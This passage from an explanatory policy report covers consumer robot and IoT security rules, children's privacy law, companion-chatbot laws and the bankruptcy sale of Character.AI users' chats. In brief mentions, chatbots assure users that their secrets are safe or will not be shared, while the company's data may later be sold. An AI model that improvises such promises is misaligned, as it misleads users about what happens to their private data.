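The programme's labelled products have not yet reached shoppers. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year* that Olivia Trusty, the FCC commissioner in charge of the rollout, expressed that hope in October 2026. The FCC is still taking comments on some of the rules, until 23 December. It proposes that makers renew their certification every three years, and is considering more frequent checks on baby monitors, home security cameras and products marketed to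 children. A robot vacuum with a camera might not belong to any of those groups.

### Compulsory rules or a voluntary label

Geller (2026) reports in *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program* that the FCC hopes the label will encourage makers to give security a higher priority. The idea is that a parent choosing between two baby monitors will prefer the one with the label, much as people use Energy Star labels to choose a fridge. A label can also set a stricter standard than a law that applies to everyone, because a company that can't meet the standard may still sell its product.

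Which? takes the opposite view and argues that buyers can't always rely on companies to do the right thing. The British government initially preferred to let the industry regulate itself, then legislated because of concerns about how few companies were following its voluntary code, according to Taylor Wessing's *The UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Bill*. ITPro's *Everything you need to know about the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure* also says the 2018 code had little impact.

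South Korea's experience with cameras also supports mandatory rules. Very few domestic manufacturers applied for its voluntary certificate, and a careless maker has little reason to volunteer for a test it expects to fail.

Insecure products can also harm people who did not buy them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024) justifies the British law partly by the harm such products can do to companies, government and society. A label helps only the buyer. A child who visits a friend with a talking toy, for example, had no say in which one the friend's parents chose.

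The case for mandatory rules seems stronger, at least for basic protections, but Britain has set its minimum so low that a robot could meet it and still let a stranger see inside someone's home. A country could combine a legal minimum with a more demanding label. The three-year renewal would improve either, since a robot that was secure when tested may not be after several updates to its servers.

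### Suing after the harm

Without a general security law to enforce, the FTC uses its power over unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads reasonable customers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. The FTC could therefore argue in the Ring case that a company shouldn't let all its staff watch customers' bedrooms, even without a rule about cameras.

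This makes the power flexible, but the FTC usually acts only after people have been exposed, and under this general law it usually can't fine a company for a first offence. It is also unclear how the law treats promises that a chatbot makes up. If Energize Lab had printed "your secrets are safe" on Eiliko's box, the FTC would have an obvious deception case. The robot said much the same to a reporter, but Energize Lab could argue that it never made that promise itself, because a language model improvised the answer.

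Children under 13 have stronger protection. The FTC amended its children's privacy rule in 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Companies now need a written security programme and a written policy on how long they keep children's data, and they may not keep it indefinitely. They also need a parent's separate permission before disclosing the data to another company, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The definition of personal information now includes voiceprints.

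Under these requirements, a toy maker could probably send a child's words to the language model that composes the reply without separate permission, but not to an advertiser. The rule applies to services aimed at children and to services whose operators know a user is a child. Energize Lab stored children's profiles, so it would struggle to deny knowing that children were using its product.

### States, toys and foreign robots

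California has required "reasonable" security in connected devices since 2020. For a device with a remote login, a maker can meet the requirement by giving each unit its own password or making the owner set one. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology calls the British Act the world's first legislation of its kind, although California's law took effect four years earlier.

Newer state laws concern what a machine says. Since January 2026, California has required companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that it's time to take a break. The law exempts voice-activated speakers that neither sustain a relationship with the user nor tend to provoke an emotional response. An Echo used as a kitchen timer is probably exempt,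 but a robot like Eiliko, which remembers its owner and reacts to moods, probably isn't. New York has had a similar law since November 2025.

California and New York will go further in early 2027, when they introduce bans on certain chatbot toys. A ban protects children from both a toy's bad answers and intruders, but only if the product counts as a children's toy.

The FCC, by contrast, restricts robots by where they are made. It has added humanoids and other advanced robots newly produced abroad to its "covered list", which restricts imports and marketing, according to Law360's *Humanoids, Other Robotics Added To FCC's Nat'l Security List*. The restriction covers robots from other countries as well as China. The law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* reports that the FCC has granted its first waiver for robots.

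Such a restriction makes sense if the worry is that a foreign government could make a manufacturer spy on its customers, but it is a poor substitute for a security test. The fault in Shark vacuums, for example, came from an American company. A rule about newly produced robots also does not change those already in people's homes.

### Character.AI: the conversations go with the company

Character.AI is a companion app whose users write its characters. It has 12 million monthly users, who typically spend two hours a day on it (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*). The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and set out to sell or license substantially all its assets (Character.AI, 2026, *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*).

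Those assets included the conversations. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some were sexual exchanges with children and adults, and that in others, users discussed self-harm and eating disorders with "therapist" characters. Each conversation came with the user's profile and IP address and, for some users, a risk score the company had assigned. A blackmailer would want much the same data, because it links a secret to clues about who told it.

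Users had reason to expect better, because the privacy policy said the company did not sell personal information "for monetary consideration", though the US Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the policy "ambiguous" about chat histories. Smalley reports that the chatbot, when asked, said it would not share anything without the user's explicit permission. Jones (2026) quotes a therapist character that gave testers a similar promise in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*.

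On 14 November, Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed the day before, as the opening bidder for most of its business. An investment firm called Octave Advisors later turned out to be backing the bidder. The signed contract, for $10 million, included promises from Character.AI about user consent and age checks, but they expired when the sale closed, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. The buyer made no commitment on privacy or safety after that. The contract also required a court order letting the chats move without anyone's further consent.

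In November a coalition of 42 attorneys general, from 41 states and the District of Columbia, objected to the sale of Character.AI's assets (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). The sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns*, 2026). State attorneys general had already asked for nine conditions on the handling of user data, but an earlier draft of the contract contained none of them (Rijo, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, 2026). The coalition complained that the buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data and could resell the conversations (Duncan, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*,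 2026).

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). That is a little over a dollar for each American account, although the money also buys the app, the brand and the AI models. Disney separately bid $20 million for a licence to some of the company's technology and certain legal claims.

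In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company says the data is moving so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, and that the buyer will not receive any accounts or data of under-18s. It denies that this is a sale to a data buyer. A judge must still approve the sale and is due to hear the case on 7 and 8 December. A court-appointed privacy ombudsman is already in place.

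Leaving out minors' accounts meets one of the states' main objections, but only for users the company knows are minors. A 15-year-old who registered as an adult could still be in the archive. The sale also includes the company's models, which it says it trains on users' conversations. Jones points out that deleting a child's chats does not show that a model no longer retains information from them, and that the FTC has previously ordered companies to destroy models built on improperly obtained data. Jones wants the court to pause the sale until someone has checked where the training data came from.

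Character.AI expects to close the sale around 31 December. Several states' chatbot safety laws take effect on 1 January, and the attorneys general say the sale could violate them, according to AiSeek's *42 state AGs move to block sale* (2026).

### Why this could happen to a robot's owner

Makers of talking toys store the same kind of conversations as Character.AI, an app maker, on the same kind of servers. Many of them are small companies, and even iRobot, a much larger one, went bankrupt. Better passwords and a secure back end would not have changed what a company's buyer could acquire, because the buyer has permission to access the data.

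A robot maker that sold its business would also be selling control of its robots. The new owner could use an ordinary update to change what every robot says, perhaps to recommend products to people whose weaknesses the old owner had recorded. No sale of a robot company is known to have led to this. Laws against deceptive practices might restrain the buyer, but the update would count as legitimate under a security standard.

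Deleting all of the owners' data when a maker fails would hurt some of them. In December 2024 Embodied, an American company, announced that it was closing and that Moxie, its $799 robot for children, would stop working without the company's servers. A child who loved the robot might have been glad if a buyer had kept it running. A court could require the buyer to get consent from each owner, or a parent, before receiving that owner's conversations. Owners who agreed would keep their companion's memory, and the old company would delete everyone else's conversations. The buyer would probably pay less for the data under this rule.
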